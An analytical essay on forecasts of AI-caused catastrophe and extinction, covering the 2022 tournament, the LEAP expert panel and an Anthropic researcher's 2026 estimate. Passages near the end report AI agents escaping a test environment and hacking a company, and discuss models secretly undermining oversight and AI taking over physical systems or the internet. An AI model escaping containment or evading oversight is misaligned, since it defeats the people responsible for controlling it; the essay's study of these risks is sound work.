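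A "yes" would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they saw only a 1% chance of that answer. Their possible later estimates had to average out to their current 0.1%, so a "no" would lower their estimate only to about 0.09% (0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% ≈ 0.1%). The skeptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question. A "no" would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have had years of progress without showing these abilities.

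Across both groups, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Better questions may exist, and several answers together could have more effect than any one alone, but the institute couldn't say how much more because it didn't know how the answers were correlated. Even so, a government that waits until 2030 for evidence to settle the matter will probably still have to choose between the two estimates.

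The skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. This difference in timing is why their forecasts were so close for harms over the next thousand years but differed nearly 200-fold for catastrophe this century.

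Their starting points also differed. Skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both comparisons leave out important differences. AGI could act on its own, unlike past technologies, and humans design it and have a chance to test it first, which mammoths could not do with humans.

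In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published the project as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. One of the more informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Participants may have trusted their peers' judgement or been uncomfortable disagreeing with them.

### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more than the experts. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

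| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes are not independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this affected all four. If they were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column would show that the evidence favors the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. The true ratio is probably nearer to that of a single question, between 2 and 4 to 1, which is modest evidence for the experts' view.

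Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The superforecasters were also closer on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They had expected less change than the experts did, both in climate technology, where this made them more accurate, and in AI, where it made them less accurate.

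Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate and far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. Many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favored these rules. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either.

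Later forecasts, made closer to the event, did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts for 2025 were about right on two AI benchmarks and fairly close on two more. The median forecast was 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which tests cybersecurity skills, partly because some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts to forecast AI progress more often.

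The superforecasters' errors in 2022 discredit their expectation that AI would advance slowly. The errors also make it hard to argue that their low extinction forecasts deserve special trust because they are good at predicting AI. But a forecast of extinction also depends on what AGI would do, which no benchmark tests. Going by the group's median answer, even a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 1% at most. Someone who now expects AGI in 2030 might give a higher probability.

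The check also found no sign that the more accurate participants held a particular view of extinction. Correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but neither side can claim that the better forecasters share its view.

Before this check, reciprocal scores had seemed to support the skeptics. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and the top 20% of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. These lower estimates would deserve more weight if people who were good at predicting others' answers were also better at predicting events.

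But there are other explanations. Superforecasters did better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may know. The people most worried about AI lost points by overestimating how worried everyone else was, which doesn't mean they were wrong about AI. Since accuracy on real events showed no such pattern, the low estimates of the best reciprocal scorers deserve little extra weight.

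### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The institute also asked members of the public how likely human extinction is by 2100. When it asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds in the form "1 in X" and listed the odds of other events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

This supports the suspicion that some people write 5% to mean "very unlikely", because most percentages they see in daily life are between 1 and 99. The same probability, written as 1 in 20, looks enormous next to a list of rare events.

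Neither answer is a good measure of what the public believes. The second, 1 in 15 million, is also implausibly low. Superforecasters and experts both gave natural causes alone about a 1 in 25,000 chance of ending humanity by 2100, and extinction from all causes can't be less likely than that. If they are right, the second answer is at least 600 times too low. The examples seem to have lowered people's estimates, just as the percentage format had raised them.

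The implications for the tournament, which used percentages, are less clear. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee of the institute said that the effect was probably smaller for participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The answers partly support this, since a superforecaster who writes 0.0001% for 2030 is not confined to whole percentages.

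A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. If switching to odds lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by a factor of 10,000, their forecasts for 2100 would become about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The groups would almost agree, and both forecasts would look far less alarming. No one has shown that the effect is nearly that large for experts, but the tournament did not test it.

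The public survey also changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which one affected the answers. One commenter proposed separating the two effects by asking some people for percentages, with rare events such as death by lightning as examples, and others for odds, with common events such as a coin landing tails. If the first group gave lower answers, the examples would be the main cause. Running the same test on AI experts would show how much of their 3% depends on how the organizers asked.

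## The 2026 expert panel on slow and rapid AI progress

Participants in the 2022 tournament made their forecasts before ChatGPT appeared, and about half of the experts dropped out. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to survey the same people about once a month for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy researchers, 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public.

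Each survey has five or six questions, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on it. The institute pays experts $2,000 for a full year and offers prizes for accuracy. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the experts invited but 28% of those who responded, while employees of the top AI labs made up 18% of those invited but 8% of those who responded. Weighting the answers to correct for these imbalances hardly changed the results, though weighting can't correct for unmeasured differences.

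Sarma and colleagues suggest that questioning the same people repeatedly may help distinguish real changes of mind from noise. In spring 2026, for example, panelists repeated a forecast from the previous summer about AI's impact by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06, a small change that can't be due to different people answering.

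### A catastrophe at two speeds

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel forecast the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Panelists gave one forecast assuming that AI progress up to 2030 is slow and another assuming that it is rapid.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that would have taken years takes months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

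Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts:

| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 |

The institute describes this as a "roughly 5x" increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but not for 2030.

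The ratio probably falls because the scenarios only specify how capable AI is in 2030. Someone who assumes slow progress until then can still expect AGI in 2045. The medians fit this explanation. Under slow progress, they imply an annual risk of about 0.02% until 2030 and 0.05% from 2030 to 2050. Under rapid progress, the annual risk is about 0.2% in both periods. In both scenarios, the risk roughly halves after 2050.

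The panel also forecast the risk of catastrophe from any cause. With rapid progress, the median forecast for 2100 was 15%, and the typical expert attributed two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the typical expert attributed about 30% of the risk to AI. If the 2% risk from AI under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is nearly 7%. Other causes would then account for about five percentage points in either scenario. Some panelists doubted that anyone could separate the causes, because they expect AI to play a part in almost any catastrophe.

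### What the comparison can't tell a government

A single forecast of catastrophe combines a belief about how fast AI will improve with a belief about what it will do. Asking for a forecast under each scenario of AI progress separates the two. When Karger and colleagues did this for the American economy, they found that experts disagreed about the long run mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do, and less because they differed on how soon it would arrive. Economists' overall growth forecasts were close together, but their range of plausible outcomes widened when they assumed rapid progress.

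In the table, the panel's forecast of the risk by 2100 is 10% if AI progress turns out to be rapid and 2% if it turns out to be slow. The difference is not a forecast of how much slowing AI down would cut the risk, because the slow and rapid worlds may also differ in other ways. Progress could be slow because the technology is harder than expected, because a war cuts off the supply of chips or because governments hold it back.

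Suppose slow progress has two equally likely causes. One is that AI is inherently hard to improve, in which case the risk is 0.5%. The other is that governments restrain a technology that could have advanced quickly, in which case the risk is 3.5%. The average is 2%, as in the table. But a treaty would move the world from rapid progress to the second kind of slow progress, cutting the risk from 10% to 3.5% rather than to 2%. A treaty could instead bring the risk below 2% if the governments that signed it later agreed on safety rules.

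Some of the gap is probably a real effect of speed. In their written explanations, both optimists and pessimists said that faster progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. To find out how much of the gap this explains, the institute would have to ask about a policy instead of a speed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, came closer by asking for the probability of harms under "business as usual". Pairing such a question with one that assumed a particular treaty would be more useful to a government.

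The same caution applies to the benefits, which the panel forecast in its next survey. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 was 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Four extra percentage points of catastrophe risk by 2050 amount to at least 32 million expected deaths, about as many as the lower disease toll would prevent in 28 years. But these three diseases are only a small part of what AI might cure, and the differences between the scenarios don't show what a policy would achieve.

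### How likely is rapid progress?

An overall forecast for 2030 requires a probability for each scenario:

P(catastrophe by 2030) = s × 0.08% + m × M + r × 1%

Here s, m and r are the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress, and M is the risk under moderate progress. The institute's summary gives no figure for M, but it presumably lies between 0.08% and 1%. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues gave average probabilities of 38.6% for slow progress, 47.4% for moderate and 14% for rapid. The other two rows in this table are invented.

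| Slow / moderate / rapid | Risk if M is 0.08% | Risk if M is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 38.6% / 47.4% / 14% | 0.21% | 0.64% |
| 10% / 40% / 50% | 0.54% | 0.91% |
| 5% / 15% / 80% | 0.82% | 0.95% |

Someone who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely could therefore agree with the panel about what AI would do at each speed of progress and still put the risk by 2030 at almost four times the economists' lower figure. This calculation is rough because it combines medians and averages from different groups.

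In LEAP's first survey, experts predicted what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" as the scenario that best matched events. The average prediction was 23%, which the institute originally reported as the chance that the average expert gave to rapid progress by 2030. But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Someone who is 90% sure that a candidate will win an election may still expect the candidate to get only 55% of the vote.

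titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it wrongly if it doesn't. The best prediction of the vote is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Working backwards, an expert with the same view of the panel who predicted a 23% vote would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

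Nobody knows how many experts reasoned this way. The question came with three and a half pages of text, and at least one superforecaster admitted answering with his own probability of rapid progress. For people who made that mistake, the original report described their beliefs accurately. titotal concludes that the result will always be hard to interpret.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended the question by arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, while a vote gives a definite answer for scoring forecasts. Ezra Karger added that the error had no large effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the rest of the report stands, but recommended asking experts for their own probability and using separate questions for scoring. That seems the better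 design, since the institute could still award prizes on the questions it can score. The economists' 14% has a similar problem, because Karger and colleagues also asked which scenario a panel of experts would choose.

The error doesn't affect the catastrophe forecasts for each scenario, which assume a speed of progress instead of predicting one, but it matters when combining those forecasts.

### A slow scenario that was too fast

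Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error about votes, also objected to the scenarios themselves. Bouchard thought even the slow scenario assumed far too much progress, and gave AI less than a one in 1,000 chance of gaining the abilities it describes by the end of 2030. For example, the scenario has robots unloading dishwashers in some homes by 2030, but Metaculus users did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. Calling this scenario "slow" could lead panelists to treat it as the least progress that might happen.

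The institute told panelists to choose the scenario that fit best overall, so a complete halt in progress would count as slow. This instruction makes the answers usable but doesn't remove the influence of the scenarios' wording. The institute could measure that influence by giving some panelists a scenario in which AI stays as it was in 2025.

Events in 2026 have weakened Bouchard's objection for software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models complete half of the tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours. These tasks have checkable answers, which makes them easier for AI than many freelance jobs, but the slow scenario only required AI to handle half of the jobs that take a day. Progress would now be slow until 2030 only if software abilities barely improved for four years, so the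 0.08% forecast applies to an increasingly unlikely scenario.

Each scenario combines progress in software with progress in robotics, so none of them describes a world with superhuman AI programmers and clumsy robots well. Such a world matters for assessing the risk of catastrophe, because RAND's team thought an AI would need control of physical systems and a way to survive without human maintainers.

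### AGI in 2050

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. A footnote instead requires the system to exceed top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is somewhat unclear which definition panelists had in mind.

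The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Because of the 20% chance that panelists don't agree by 2100, the experts' answers imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057. These dates are decades later than those of the *AI 2027* team.

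AI has since advanced much faster than the panel expected on several narrower questions. In 2025 the median expert predicted a score of 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models reached 94% by September 2026, as Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

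Experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. In May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the best model's time horizon at just over three hours. In November, it estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-hour horizon in May would have grown to eight hours by about October.

These results suggest that 2050 is too late a date for AGI, but they don't show by how much. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single one that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years after AI had mastered the rest. AI that can prove a famous conjecture may still be unreliable as a research assistant. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI found that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own employees on any task drawn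 from its work.

Someone who distrusts the panel's dates can still use its catastrophe forecasts by giving rapid progress a higher probability, as in the calculation above. However, experts who think rapid progress is unlikely may not have thought much about its consequences, so their 10% for 2100 could be less carefully considered than their 2%.

### From 50 deaths to everyone

The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. The median chance of a global catastrophe by then was 5%, even with rapid AI progress. Some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity, but others were less confident that this would happen.

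A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave over seven billion people alive. Estimating the risk of extinction means multiplying the panel's forecast by the chance that such a catastrophe would kill everyone. LEAP's survey of major risks does not give that chance. In the 2022 tournament, extinction made up 18% of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 in the superforecasters' forecasts and 25% in the AI experts'. Applying those shares to the 2026 panel's medians gives a 1.8 to 2.5% chance of extinction by 2100 with rapid progress and 0.4 to 0.5% with slow progress.

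Those shares come from different people, who were not assuming any particular speed of progress. The share could be higher after rapid progress, because an AI with capable robots would depend less on human maintainers and could keep looking for survivors. It could be lower if equally capable AI helped people defend themselves. The institute could find out what its experts think by asking them for the probability of extinction in each scenario.

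This calculation also leaves out extinction without a sudden catastrophe. If humanity dwindled over several centuries after losing control of its institutions, there might never be a five-year period in which a tenth of the people alive died.

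## An Anthropic researcher's estimate of over 10% within a decade

Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Three months after that survey closed, a senior researcher at Anthropic gave a more than 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years.

He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a series of posts on X, he accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Coxon gave no probability, but Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it could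 "kill us all by the end of the decade".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that evening that Coxon was correct. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on supervising very capable AI, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees tended to be more worried than junior ones.

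Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Lichtenberg thinks the timing of Coxon's post helped, because most Americans had turned against new data centers by then. He also describes how repetition alone can make a claim seem more plausible. This can happen with true and false warnings alike, so the size of the audience is not evidence either way.

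Politicians reacted within about two days. Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and arranged a briefing for his colleagues, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That week, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety, according to Fortune (2026). But by early December, Congress had passed none of the main bills on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

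Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September asking AI companies to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly agreed. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

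### Ten percent of what, and by when

Other insiders' figures often appear next to Hubinger's, but they cover different outcomes and periods. Neel Nanda's comes from The Jerusalem Post (*AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*), Hinton's from MIRI, Amodei's from Axios, and the last two from Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Time limit reported |
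|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Human extinction | None |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | Over 50% | "Existential threat" | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | Over 80% | "Doom" | None |
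| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Over 95% | "Doom" | None |

Hubinger and Hinton both mention 10%, but Hinton's figure covers twice as many years. Hinton's two figures differ fivefold, perhaps because an existential threat can include outcomes that some people survive.

Some insiders gave no number. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction but thought humanity would need a lot of luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. If people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently,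 after which "most people could die". This is not quite a forecast of extinction, since it doesn't say that everyone would die.

A condition can make an enormous difference. Suppose an insider gives a 70% chance of extinction within three years if there is no regulation and no slowdown. If the same person thinks one or the other is 90% likely, and would then put the risk at 2%, the overall estimate is:

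0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 2% = 8.8%

A headline that left out the condition would make this person's estimate look about eight times as high. Hubinger states no condition in his post, so his figure presumably already allows for the chance that governments or companies slow AI down.

### What the number rests on

Hubinger's post includes no calculation. His reason, that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, supports a high risk if someone builds it. But a ten-year forecast also depends on how likely someone is to build it in that time, which he doesn't mention.

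Hinton said on the BBC the day after Coxon resigned that a 10% chance of extinction was reasonable, although he regards such probabilities as "gut feeling". Shendruk calls these figures "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that averaging several hunches only produces another hunch. She is right that nobody has measured the risk, but an estimate of 0.01% would also be a hunch, so the lack of data is no reason to think the risk is small.

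Yann LeCun dismisses such numbers, but his own view also compares two probabilities: according to Axios, he thinks doom from AI is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also thought AI was less likely than nuclear war to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought it was about five times as likely to cause extinction.

Axios argues that it would be reckless not to take insiders seriously, because they see models that the public does not. That access gives them an advantage in judging how fast AI is improving. Outsiders can't easily check their judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its assessment, to avoid helping rival developers. But METR reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what it meant.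 Insiders have much less of an advantage in predicting what a superintelligence would do to people, because they have never had one to study.

In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman disputes an assumption behind many of the warnings, that AI will soon be able to keep improving itself without people. He accepts that some systems already improve parts of themselves. AlphaEvolve, for example, has found better algorithms for training the language model it runs on. But he compares this to chemists who can make some of the components of a cell but are nowhere near making a living one.

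Even if he is right about that, he could be wrong about the danger, because people working with AI might build superintelligence without ever leaving it to improve itself alone. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic. His argument is a better reason to expect a slower takeoff than no takeoff.

### The charge of marketing

Anthropic was weeks away from a public share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took Hubinger's post for an advertisement. Such a warning could help the company by making its technology sound powerful and by encouraging strict regulation, which might keep out smaller rivals. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, had earlier called Anthropic's warnings a "sales pitch". He now wanted the share sale halted until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to Berrien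 in *AI Insiders Reveal The Nightmare Scenario Keeping Them Up At Night*.

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Drake Thomas, who still worked at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Thomas's statement is weaker evidence than Coxon's departure, because Coxon actually gave up the money.

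Anthropic also planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of what its executives believe, since companies list many remote dangers in share offerings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Anthropic's behavior is harder to interpret. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin pointed to the company's $500 billion of deals for computing power. Amodei replied by listing things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business, including strong safeguards against biological weapons. He argued that a company has far more influence over the industry's standards if it is at the frontier. If he believes this, he can sincerely fear AI and still race to build it, though the argument is also very convenient for a company that wants to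 be at the frontier.

The accusation of marketing is probably wrong about Coxon and doubtful about most of the others, but sincere people can be badly mistaken. *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* mentions a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away.

The motives of people who dismiss the risk are also a poor guide to whether they are right. In The Nightly's *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade* (2026), Perry Metzger, who chairs a group that wants to limit AI regulation, called the supposed threats "implausible" and the people describing them "nuts". To rebut the argument, he would need to show which step fails.

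### How ten years became four

The decade in Hubinger's estimate ends in September 2036. Shendruk quotes his post correctly but a few lines later describes the estimate as "the greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030".

The mistake probably came from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", which gave a date but no probability. Hubinger's reply gave a probability and a later date. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combines Hubinger's probability with Coxon's date in the headline, producing a forecast that neither man made, although the article gives Hubinger's ten years. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, does the opposite and attaches Hubinger's later date to Coxon's warning. Other outlets wrote "within the decade", which could mean either date.

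To see how much the change matters, suppose the hazard rate, h, is the same every year. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years means a 90% chance of surviving all ten:

(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.9, so h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05%

At this rate, the chance of extinction between September 2026 and the end of 2030, a period of about 4.3 years, is 4.4%. In Shendruk's version it is 10%, more than twice as high. If that were correct and the danger continued at the same rate, the chance would reach about 22% by September 2036.

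Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is the same every year, though. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted on LessWrong as evhub (2025), he said that most current language models were "pretty well aligned" and that he worried about future ones. If the danger begins only with superintelligence, and superintelligence arrives in September 2031, the whole 10% risk falls in the forecast's last five years, at about 2.1% a year.

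| Chance of extinction by | Same risk every year | No risk before September 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| September 2028 | 2.1% | 0% |
| End of 2030 | 4.4% | 0% |
| September 2033 | 7.1% | 4.1% |
| September 2036 | 10% | 10% |

The 2031 date is only an example, and someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would put more of the risk before 2030. But anyone who thinks today's AI is harmless and superintelligence is several years away would see almost no risk before 2030, so "10% by 2030" would be far too high for them.

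### What two safe years would show

If everyone is still alive in September 2028, that will be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate under Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on a probability. Many people will probably still say that Hubinger was wrong.

Take two hypotheses, that the risk over the decade is 10% and that it is 0.1%, and suppose they start out equally likely. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of surviving the first two years is 97.9% on the first hypothesis and 99.98% on the second. After two safe years, the probability of the 10% hypothesis is:

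0.5 × 0.979 / (0.5 × 0.979 + 0.5 × 0.9998) ≈ 49.5%

The probability has fallen by half a percentage point. If the danger doesn't begin until 2031, it hasn't fallen at all, because both hypotheses predicted that everyone would survive until then.

Survival is much better evidence against more extreme forecasts. An estimate of 70% within three years implies only a 30% chance that humanity lasts that long. If that estimate and one of almost no risk start out equally likely to be correct, three years of survival reduce the probability of the 70% estimate from 50% to about 23%. This holds only if there was no regulation or slowdown during those years, because the forecast covers only that case.

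Hubinger might still have to change his estimate after two safe years. If the risk is the same every year, the chance of extinction in the remaining eight would be about 8%, but if all the danger comes later, it would stay at 10%. He could also repeat "10% within the next decade" in 2028, about a new decade, without contradicting himself. A forecast that its author can renew every year is very hard to refute. According to Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Amodei made a claim in September that can be checked sooner, that AI could potentially take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. A year without such a takeover wouldn't fully refute this claim either, because it is about what AI could do.

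Counting safe years is also misleading because anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, whether the risk was 0.1% or 90%. If humanity had gone extinct, nobody would be left to check. Survivors therefore can't work out the risk of extinction from their own record the way an insurer can work out the risk of fire by counting the houses that burned down.

Survival seems to be some evidence that the risk is low, even though nobody could have observed anything else. A Russian roulette player who is alive after pulling the trigger 50 times has excellent reason to suspect that the gun is empty. For a risk as small as 1% a year, however, it hardly matters whether survival counts as evidence, because the probability in the example above is either 49.5% or 50%.

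Smaller incidents are more informative because people survive to record them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Suppose such an incident is twice as likely under the 10% hypothesis as under the 0.1% hypothesis. Observing one would then raise the probability of the 10% hypothesis from 50% to 67%, a much larger change than two safe years produce. The factor of two is invented, but the two sides can use evidence to debate it. A skeptic could reply that incidents like this one prompt companies to improve their security.

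### Anthropic's "low" risk in July 2026

A few weeks before Coxon resigned, Anthropic published a much more reassuring assessment. Its *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models low as of 15 July. The previous report had rated it very low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's argument depends heavily on the claim that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight. If they were good at it, Anthropic's not having seen severe misalignment would be much less reassuring.

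METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review but made no redactions.

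Anthropic called the risk low in August, and in September Hubinger, its head of alignment science, put the chance of human extinction above 10%. The two claims are compatible because the August report covers only Anthropic's models on a single date, while Hubinger's estimate covers every AI system that anyone builds before September 2036. Similarly, a 40-year-old smoker can have a low risk of dying this month and a high risk of eventually dying from smoking.

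Hubinger held both views long before the controversy. In his November 2025 essay, he wrote that if he had to choose, he would probably pick the values the model Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection over those a typical human would reach. He was still very worried about later systems.

"Low" is imprecise, too. Some people would call a 1% chance of catastrophe in a year low, and that is about what Hubinger's estimate implies if the risk is the same every year. The report also concerns catastrophic harm in general, which is broader than extinction.

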